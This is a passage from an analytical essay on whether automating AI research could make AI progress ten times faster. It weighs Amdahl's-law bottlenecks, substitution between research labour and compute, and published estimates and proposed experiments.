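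### The dispute over AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess that AI with superhuman coding skills would make software progress five times as fast was the first of AI 2027's four progress multipliers. Steve Newman, who thought the forecast too fast, lists them in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*:

| Level of AI | What it can do | Multiplier | Most work that could stay slow under Amdahl's law |
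|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task that the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply | 5 | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | 25 | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 | 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | 0.05% |

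The forecast depends heavily on these numbers. By AI 2027's median estimates, people without AI would need 19 years to get from the second level to the third, and another 95 to reach the fourth. At a constant 25 times that speed, the 19 years of work would take about nine months, and at a constant 250 times, the 95 years would take less than five months.

Newman objected that such speed-ups are possible only if almost every detail of the work gets faster. In the comments under his post, he imagined AI R&D as 200 activities, each taking up at least 0.1% of the work, with AI far better than people at 150, moderately better at 40, and no better at the last 10. Those 10 would make up at least 1% of the work, so progress could be at most 100 times as fast.

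This example rules out multipliers of 250 and 2,000, but not a tenfold speed-up. That would be impossible only if the slow activities took at least 10% of the original time. Newman gave no estimate of the real share, but pointed out that AI R&D includes much more than running experiments. People also clean data, design evaluations and manage training runs, and some of this work may need experts from other fields.

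AI 2027 anticipated this objection. It describes a hypothetical AI that chooses experiments extremely well but is worse than people at carrying them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of 2. But research could still go more than twice as fast if the AI chose much better experiments. Suppose a team would normally need 12 experiments, one after another, to find a good text filter, but the AI chooses more informative ones and needs only 4. The team finishes in a third of the time, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

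This reply is sound, because Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. Newman doubted that the reply applied widely enough. For example, choosing better experiments won't do much to improve a model's answers to subjective questions if nobody can reliably judge those answers. He also expected AI to learn to carry out experiments long before it learned to choose them well.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports that order. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but in the test described earlier, when researchers had chosen a strong next step, it rarely suggested a better one. However, Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. AI's ability to choose experiments may therefore lag behind by less than Newman expected.

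### Greenblatt's reply and Newman's concession

Ryan Greenblatt replied that Newman's 10 slow activities would not stay at human speed. AI 2027's superhuman AI researchers would work 30 times faster than people and be 30 times as numerous. Even if they were only as good as people at those 10 activities, they would do them 30 times faster. That 1% of the work would then take a thirtieth of the time, which raises the ceiling on the overall speed-up from 100 to 3,000 times, even if the extra copies didn't help.

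Greenblatt illustrated this with pure mathematics, which he assumed needs no compute for experiments. If someone made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. He concluded that an argument against very large multipliers has to be based on a shortage of compute, not on tasks at which AI is merely average.

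"Compute" is slightly too narrow here, because faster thinking also doesn't shorten the wait for data that only people can provide, or for a training run whose calculations have to happen in order. But Greenblatt's main point holds, since a worker who thinks 30 times faster does every thinking task 30 times faster at the same quality.

Newman answered that speed doesn't help if the work is unusable. Many very fast AI workers might be worth little if they chose experiments badly, and a company would still need people to choose the experiments. Greenblatt replied that such AI would not yet count as a superhuman AI researcher.

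Newman had taken "superhuman AI researcher" to mean AI that was good at what people with that job title do. AI 2027 meant the term to cover everything that researchers and engineers do to improve AI, though it was inclined to treat data collection separately. Given this broader definition, Newman no longer expected Amdahl's law to limit progress after AI reached each level. But he thought reaching each level might take longer, because AI would first have to become good at even the task it was worst at.

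Newman still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, though he said his intuition might be wrong. He wanted to know how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check. He also doubted that better AI could produce such speed-ups while the supply of chips, human data and experts hardly changed. He asked for a full description of the work that goes into a new model, and Epoch AI has since provided part of it in a list of more than sixty tasks. Greenblatt also thought AI 2027's multipliers were too high, but he thought people would need less time between levels than the forecast assumed.

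### AI that does some of the thinking or all of it

Suppose AI research consisted only of thinking, and AI thought 30 times as fast as people. If AI could do only 90% of the work and people did the rest, research would go 7.7 times as fast. If AI then became as good as people at the remaining 10%, research would go 30 times as fast. Newman's argument applies before that improvement and Greenblatt's applies after it. A company's speed-up could therefore go from below tenfold to far above it when its AI becomes as good as people at a few remaining tasks.

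Waiting for experiments makes this jump much smaller. In the 100-day project described earlier, the team spent 25 days waiting and 75 days on everything else:

| What changes | Project time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI does 90% of the team's own work 30 times faster | 34.8 days | 2.9 |
| AI does all of the team's own work 30 times faster | 27.5 days | 3.6 |
| The same, and better-chosen experiments need a quarter of the time | 8.8 days | 11.4 |

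Even when AI does all the thinking, the project speeds up more than tenfold only if the team also needs less time for experiments. So for AI that can do everything, AI 2027's argument about better choices matters more than the argument about speed.

AI companies are still in the first situation. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but also that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Newman's argument fits better for now, but the share of work that AI cannot do is shrinking quickly.

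In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) use an economic model and find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Their model covers research on hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

People may also find new tasks to do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes an "expanding pie" model, in which AI takes over the old tasks but researchers keep discovering that further progress needs something new that AI cannot yet do. Progress could then be very rapid while people remained central to it. The report also describes an "Amdahl's law model", in which the same human tasks keep holding back progress. Newman, Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote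 AI 2027, contributed to the report.

Toner and colleagues warn that new evidence may not settle the disagreement in advance. If AI fails at a simple task, such as using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect fast progress can blame poor tools that someone will soon fix, and if it succeeds, people who expect slow progress can say the task was unusually easy to define and check. They suggest watching whether human researchers keep having to take on new kinds of difficult work, which would be evidence for the expanding pie.

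### How well one task can make up for another

In the text-filter example, good choices made up for slow experiments. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a team that divides its effort sensibly does σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the team needs the two tasks in fixed proportions, however cheap one becomes. The higher σ is, the more easily extra work on the fast task makes up for a shortage of the slow one.

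For a job with many tasks, let fᵢ be the share of time that task i took originally, and sᵢ how many times faster it has become. If the team can redistribute its time, the speed-up of the whole is:

S = (sum of fᵢ × sᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, both exponents are −1. The formula becomes 1 divided by the sum of fᵢ/sᵢ, which is Amdahl's law.

Suppose half of the work becomes instantaneous and the other half stays at its old speed. If σ is below 1, the fast half drops out of the sum, which leaves an overall speed-up of S = 0.5^(1/(σ−1)). This ceiling is 2 at σ = 0 and 4 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.7 it is about 10, so the work as a whole can go about ten times faster even though half of it has not sped up.

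| σ | Half the work 10 times faster | Half the work 100 times faster | Half the work instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.8 | about 10 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |

The formula above is undefined at σ = 1, where the Cobb-Douglas function replaces it. With equal shares, that function is the square-root rule that Cotra uses.

The first column shows why it is hard to infer the ceiling from what companies have achieved so far. When half of the work goes 10 times faster, the speed-up is between 1.8 and 3.2 for every σ in the table. METR's range for the acceleration at Anthropic, roughly 1.3 to 3, covers most of these results. But when AI becomes much faster still, the speed-up depends heavily on σ.

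The value of σ also changes how much of the work can stay slow without ruling out a tenfold speed-up. The limit is 10% at σ = 0, about 32% at σ = 0.5 and about 50% at σ = 0.7. Newman's 1% would allow a 10,000-fold speed-up at σ = 0.5, although the formula is unreliable at such extremes.

Above σ = 1, the team can largely abandon the slow work. Suppose researchers initially divide their time equally between two lines of research that both make training more efficient. AI makes one line 30 times faster but does not speed up the other. At σ = 2, overall progress is 15.5 times as fast, because researchers move most of their effort to the line where AI helps.

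Using a single σ for all of AI R&D is a simplification, because two ways of improving an algorithm may replace each other easily, whereas writing a training program and running it do not. For research labour and compute, the two inputs that matter most here, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* gets different results from two versions of its model.

### Jones's model of AI in research

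In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones applies the same mathematics to research in any field. He imagines a laboratory with a fixed budget to spend on people or machines. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the work as a whole.

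Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a number θ (theta), which converts to the elasticity as σ = 1/(1−θ). His main examples use θ = −1, or σ = 0.5. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. They compared teams made up of different people, so their results are only indirect evidence about machines.

In the examples, a third of the budget initially goes to machines and other things besides labour, which is roughly their share in US and OECD statistics.

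| Change | How many times faster progress goes |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do | 2.25 |
| The same, but only for half of the machines' tasks | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 25% of people's tasks | 4 |
| Machines become infinitely productive and take over 90% of people's tasks | 225 |

In the first case, people's tasks still account for two thirds of the original spending, so progress can go at most (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. The second case allows for equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, which better AI does not improve. Even automating every task makes progress only 2.25 times as fast if machines start with half of the tasks and take over the other half at their existing level of productivity.

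Jones also calculates what a tenfold speed-up requires, because he uses that factor to define transformative AI. At σ = 0.5, machines have to take over at least about half of the tasks that people do now, however productive they are. If they take over 60%, they also have to become about 100 times as productive. At 80%, about 10 times is enough. Taking over more tasks therefore matters more than becoming much better at a few. If σ = 0 instead, the same formula implies that machines have to take over at least 85% of people's tasks.

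As evidence that bottlenecks are strong, Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take a person a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much. He expects AI's effect to differ greatly between fields. He thinks superintelligent AI could enormously speed up progress in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. Particle physics and drug development might speed up only modestly, because they depend on experiments. AI R&D lies in between, since its experiments are digital but still use scarce chips.

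Jones associates Amdahl's law with θ = −1, which is right if the effort spent on each task stays fixed. In his model, however, the laboratory moves money from tasks that have become cheap to those that are still slow. With this reallocation, θ = −1 allows at most a fourfold speed-up when half of the work becomes instantaneous, whereas Amdahl's law allows at most a twofold one. Once effort can move between tasks, Amdahl's law corresponds to σ = 0.

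Shifting spending between tasks may be harder for an AI company than for the laboratory in Jones's model. Jones holds the prices of labour and machines constant, so money saved on one task buys more of another. A company that saves money on coding could try to buy more chips for experiments, but if the leading companies together want more chips than factories can make, the price will rise. Jones's results also describe only the immediate increase in speed, not how long it would last.

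### Why extra copies help less than extra speed

Jones's laboratory can put as many machines on a task as it can pay for. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so many workers can usefully share a piece of research at any moment. His example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install and test them, and then build on the results.

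The usual economic models allow for some waste when teams grow. With the exponent λ described earlier, each doubling of the workforce adds less speed per person hired than the one before, but it always speeds up progress by the same percentage. A company could therefore reach any speed by adding enough workers. Trammell instead puts a ceiling on speed that depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's agent teams are one example, because they let a single project make good use of more agents.

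AI workers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large but limited one-time rise in the number of workers that research can use. But copies also tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. Companies may eventually be able to train AI workers to differ more in how they think than people do.

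Trammell's argument is about the number of workers, and it doesn't rule out gains from making each worker faster. If a project can use at most 1,000 workers, adding another million doesn't help. But if those 1,000 workers each think 30 times faster, they also finish the steps that have to happen in order 30 times faster, including reading each other's results and agreeing on what to do next.

A hypothetical project with 100 workers requires 10 days of thinking in which each step depends on the one before, 1,000 worker-days of tasks that they can divide among themselves, and 5 days for experiments to run.

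| Team | Thinking in sequence | Divided tasks | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 10 days | 10 days | 5 days | 25 days | 1 |
| 10,000 workers at human speed | 10 days | 0.1 days | 5 days | 15.1 days | 1.7 |
| 100 workers, 30 times faster | 0.3 days | 0.3 days | 5 days | 5.7 days | 4.4 |
| 10,000 workers, 30 times faster | 0.3 days | almost none | 5 days | 5.3 days | 4.7 |

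Making the existing workers 30 times faster helps much more than having 100 times as many. Once the workers are fast, adding more makes hardly any difference. Neither change shortens the experiments, which on their own keep the speed-up below 5. Trammell notes that extra compute lets a company run more series of experiments at once, but shortening each series takes better technology, such as faster chips. The speed of AI workers is also limited, because their thinking is a series of calculations and, as Chan and colleagues point out, there is a limit to how fast hardware can run.

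The long-run outcome depends on how quickly companies raise the ceiling on useful workers. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, Trammell's model gives the same result as the usual models. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate forever. Even then, a company could still pass a tenfold threshold.

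Researchers have hardly begun to measure this ceiling. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to larger and larger teams of agents and comparing their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to repeat each other's work, and how much improved coordination tools help.

Greenblatt makes a rough estimate of what speed and numbers could achieve together in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of compute:

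| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All like the median at a leading AI company | The usual mix | All like the 100 best in the world |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI workers think 50 times faster than people, so they experience 50 years of work in one calendar year. About a factor of 3 of the speed-up comes from working around the clock. Some of the rest comes from coordinating better and passing easy tasks to weaker, faster models.

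Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so AutomatedCorp should also make progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp. His best guess is that its software progress would be about 20 times faster. By the formula used earlier, that would make overall progress just over ten times as fast if compute kept growing at its old rate.

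The comparison counts extra speed in full but heavily discounts extra workers. Greenblatt sets the exponent on the number of workers at about 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, so having fifty times as many workers multiplies labour by only about 3.2, while making workers fifty times faster multiplies it by fifty.

One objection is that losing labour may hurt more than gaining it helps. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would grow much less wheat, but having a hundred times the usual amount would hardly increase the harvest, because land would then be the limit. AI companies may likewise already have roughly the right balance of staff and chips. Greenblatt doubts this, because the compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either labour or compute useless. A commenter replied that the number of experiments close to the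 size of the largest models had not grown in the same way, and that these experiments might be the limit.

Some AI researchers expect the same obstacle. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times faster, for 900 times as much thinking in total. Forethought concluded from the interviews that compute for experiments would probably still hold back progress.

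## Estimating how far extra research labour can replace computing power

The five researchers Forethought interviewed also guessed that, with 900 times as much thinking but no extra chips, that imaginary company might make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, though they stressed how unsure they were. That range includes a tenfold speed-up, but whether a company could reach it depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of compute.

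When agents take over coding, engineers can move to other tasks and the company can copy a good agent as often as it likes, but neither gives it more chips. Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

### A formula with two inputs

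Economists who study this question usually reduce AI research to two inputs, compute and labour:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is the percentage by which 1% more compute raises the pace at that starting point. The exponent ρ (rho) equals Benjamin Jones's θ and is related to the elasticity of substitution, σ, by ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. Setting ρ = 0 and α = 0.5 gives Cotra's square-root rule again.

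If ρ is negative, even unlimited labour can speed up research only so far. Suppose K stays at 1 while L grows. L^ρ is then 1 divided by an ever larger number, so it shrinks towards zero and the second term disappears:

highest possible Y = α^(1/ρ)

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2), or 4. Other values of ρ give very different results:

| ρ | σ | Pace with twice the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Ceiling | Labour needed for a tenfold pace |
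|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 | Impossible |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 4 | Impossible |
| −0.3 | 0.77 | 1.39 | 4.8 | 10 | About 560 million times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 | About 810 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 1,024 | About 200 times |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | None | 100 times |

A tenfold speed-up is impossible if the substitution parameter is −0.5, possible only in theory at −0.3, and achievable with a large AI workforce at −0.2. The elasticity of substitution, σ, differs by only 0.06 between the last two cases. Economists cannot measure σ that precisely for a young industry with few companies.

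The ceiling also depends on the weight α. It is exactly 10 when ρ equals the base-10 logarithm of α, which is about −0.3 for α = 0.5. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes about two thirds of AI companies' research spending. If companies divide their money efficiently, α is also about two thirds. The ceiling then exceeds 10 only if ρ is above about −0.18, and at ρ = −0.2 it is 7.6, compared with 32 for α = 0.5.

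With α = 0.5, these ceilings are half those for two equal tasks in the previous section, because here no effort can move to the slow half. At ρ = −1, the two-input formula is Amdahl's law.

Y covers only software progress. By the earlier calculation, software progress has to go about 19 times as fast for overall AI progress to go ten times as fast. With α = 0.5, this speed-up is possible only if ρ is above about −0.24, and even at ρ = −0.2 it would take 62,000 times as much labour.

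### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the compute objection, which is that better planning can reduce the compute needed for experiments only up to a point. Sceptics argue that once planning is as good as it can be, research won't continue at the higher speed if the stock of chips is fixed, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments.

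The economic form of the objection implies a numerical limit on the speed-up. Epoch AI had pointed to a 2014 study of US manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated σ for labour and capital at 0.7. Davidson rounds this to ρ = −0.4, which gives a ceiling of about 6. Davidson had heard that economists' other estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which give ceilings from about 2 to 100. If AI research resembles most of these industries, no number of AI researchers could make software progress ten times as fast.

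Davidson gives several reasons to doubt the resemblance. Economists made these estimates from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas full automation could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. Most of the estimates also cover short periods, and those for longer periods tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that people need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. A factory may need years for this, but Davidson thinks fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks.

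The studies also measured the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress at a company would be six times as fast if all its staff were as good as its best employee than if they were all as good as its median one. AI research can also reduce the compute that experiments need. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same compute. Some improvements, such as better tools around an existing model, need hardly any large experiments, and a company can concentrate on whichever improvements are least limited by compute.

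These are good reasons not to use a number from manufacturing. To get a better one, Davidson works backwards from the ceiling. Unlimited AI labour could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the software. Most of this has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. Davidson therefore finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

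That step is circular if the question is whether a tenfold speed-up is possible. The researchers Forethought interviewed were less confident. If 900 times as much thinking means L = 900, and their guesses refer to software progress, then a guessed speed-up of 2 implies a ρ of about −1, and a guess of 20 implies about −0.07. Davidson admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Davidson also argues that the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This is reasonable for predicting when an explosion would end, but a tenfold speed-up would come much earlier. With 1,000 times as much labour, software progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only just over 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2.

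Davidson tentatively puts the probability at 10% to 40% that effective training compute will rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the past rate Aschenbrenner estimates, software improvements would take a decade to produce that rise. Davidson's estimate is therefore close to a probability that software progress will be ten times as fast as in the past for a full year.

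### What spending on chips implies

In the comments under the note, one reader argued against a strongly negative ρ by pointing out that compute had grown enormously, while the number of people working on leading AI systems had grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, the reader reasoned, the shortage of labour would have become a severe bottleneck long ago.

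The formula also predicts how companies should spend their money. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible will choose K and L so that:

spending on compute / spending on labour = (α / (1 − α)) × (K/L)^ρ

If ρ is negative, compute's share of the budget falls as chips get cheaper and companies buy more of them per researcher. If compute per researcher grows 10,000-fold, spending on compute should fall about 40-fold relative to spending on labour at ρ = −0.4, and about sixfold at ρ = −0.2. AI companies' spending has not shifted this way, and compute is now their largest research expense.

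Davidson found this argument compelling, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he said it holds only if K means compute in general. Researchers may instead need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown enormously, so a company has to keep buying compute just to run the same number of such experiments. In that case, we would expect heavy spending on chips if ρ were negative.

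### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both versions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the first attempt to estimate σ from data on AI companies. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

Their method relies on prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs low will use σ% more compute per employee. So σ is the slope in this equation, where w is the wage and r is the price of compute:

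ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

The first version uses research compute for K. It gives σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. At that value, labour could replace compute so well that the formula has no ceiling.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's main models. It gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or a standard error of 0.42 with the guesswork included. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour without extra experiments would not speed up research at all. If σ were two of the larger standard errors above the estimate, it would still be only about 0.73, which gives a ceiling of about 7 if α = 0.5.

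The two versions disagree because they imply opposite price movements. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of their spending fell, as happens when one input can easily replace another. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour could not easily replace them.

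Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways (standard errors in brackets):

| Data or method | σ, using compute | σ, using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have helped | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only, with the best wage data | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
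| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimates in the first column are less stable than that suggests. With different compute prices, σ falls below 1, which would mean that labour and compute limit each other rather than act as substitutes. With data from 2020 onwards, the estimate is less than one standard error above 1.

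The second column looks steadier partly because Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio of research compute to training compute. They had no yearly figures for research compute, only a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data. Once the equation accounts for training compute, the only thing left to explain is how many people each company employed. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio has changed.

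The ratio probably varies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The estimate mentioned earlier, that final runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, also suggests a ratio much higher than one to three, although people draw the line between research and training differently.

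Better records would only partly help, because compute got cheaper, models grew and companies hired all at once in these years. No company multiplied its research labour while its compute stayed the same, which is the situation the formula has to predict. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the model treats all workers as equally skilled and fast. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

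Whitfill and Wu asked whether software progress could become explosive, which is implausible in their model if σ is below 1. A tenfold speed-up is less demanding. At σ = 0.83, an explosion would be very unlikely in their model, but the ceiling on the speed-up would still be 32 if α = 0.5.

### Do experiments have to grow with the largest models?

The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two versions depends on how large an experiment has to be. If tests on small models reliably show what will work on large ones, a company can run more tests as its software improves, and the first version is more accurate. The second is more accurate if useful tests have to grow along with the largest training run, as in the earlier example.

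Some evidence suggests that small experiments can produce innovations used in large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s (widely used AI chips), which a university department could afford. But the paper also notes that checking an idea at full scale takes far more compute, and that nobody outside the companies knows how far compute limits leading AI research.

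A count of innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major discovery. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports University of Chicago research which found that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to find and test. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, extrapolate that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Both help large models more than small ones. So even if half of all innovations came from small experiments, most of the progress may have come from the rest.

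If most improvements depend on scale, a shortage of chips limits the gains from better algorithms as well as the testing of them. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches 10. After that, however many AI researchers a company had, the better algorithms they found would not improve its models until it had more training compute.

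Davidson makes a historical argument on the other side. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. One commenter replied that the number of these experiments may not have fallen within each leading company. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend half its compute on 500 experiments, each a thousandth the size of the main run. Davidson was not certain how the number had changed inside companies, so testing the argument requires the same missing figures as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

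AI might also change how far labour can replace compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed number x represents how far researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is good enough, x is 1,000. As long as x stays the same, it has no effect on σ. But if better AI researchers could learn as much from a test with a ten-thousandth of the compute, they could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Extra labour would then be replacing compute, and data from before 2025 would not show this.

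### An experiment that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data and should now run experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to give teams random amounts of both labour and experiment compute. Since this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

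The survey would help estimate α but could hardly measure ρ. With α = 0.5, doubling labour raises the pace by 41% at ρ = 0 and by 37% at ρ = −0.5. No manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these, even though a tenfold speed-up is possible at ρ = 0 but not at ρ = −0.5. With 100 times as much labour, the speed-ups would be 10 and 3.3, a difference that even a rough experiment could detect.

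Labour therefore has to vary by a factor of 100 or more while compute stays fixed. That was impossible with human staff, but a company can do it with AI agents. Trammell proposed a test in which teams with different numbers of agents work on the same problem. A company could extend this test by randomly assigning each team 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units of labour. Some teams should get the extra labour as more copies of the agent, and others as more thinking by each agent.

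The company would then need to repeat the test with increasingly large target models, keeping the compute for experiments the same. If heavily staffed teams kept their advantage, and their improvements still worked in a full-sized training run, useful experiments would not have to grow with the models. If the advantage shrank with each increase in size, Whitfill and Wu's second version would be more accurate. Ho and Whitfill point out that very few organisations have enough compute for the last step.

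The test should also run for several rounds, with each team using the improvements it has already found. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* argues that the two-input formula describes only a single period. The formula leaves out how a growing stock of ideas makes the same chips and agents more productive later, so a low ceiling in one round could rise in the next.

No AI company appears to have published an experiment of this kind. METR (2026) did part of this in July, in a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR proposes comparing people and agents by what they achieve for a given total budget, including wages, the cost of running agents and the cost of experiments. This can show whether people or agents are better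 value, but adding the costs together hides how far one input can replace another.

The closest experiment so far holds compute fixed and varies the quality of the researcher. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight new problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Participants only planned experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran everyone's code, using at most 40 hours of computing on a single H100. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the best expert on each problem to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

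This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace some experiment compute. It does not give a value for ρ, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared different researchers instead of adding labour of the same kind. They also chose problems that fit on one chip and gave quick feedback, so the result does not show whether the savings would apply to near-frontier experiments.

Since December 2025, the compute advantage of the best models has doubled about every three months, as newer models match the experts' results much sooner than their predecessors did. If that continued, and held for large experiments too, a tenfold saving would be only about six months away. But the models' final scores after the full 40 hours, measured relative to the experts' without adjusting for compute, have doubled only about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

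## Working out whether the speed-up grows or fades over time

A ceiling limits how fast research can go at one moment, but the pace changes as research produces better AI. Better AI enlarges the research workforce, while each discovery leaves fewer easy ones for later. Economists compare these two effects using a single number, r, the returns to research effort.

### The simplest model of the feedback loop

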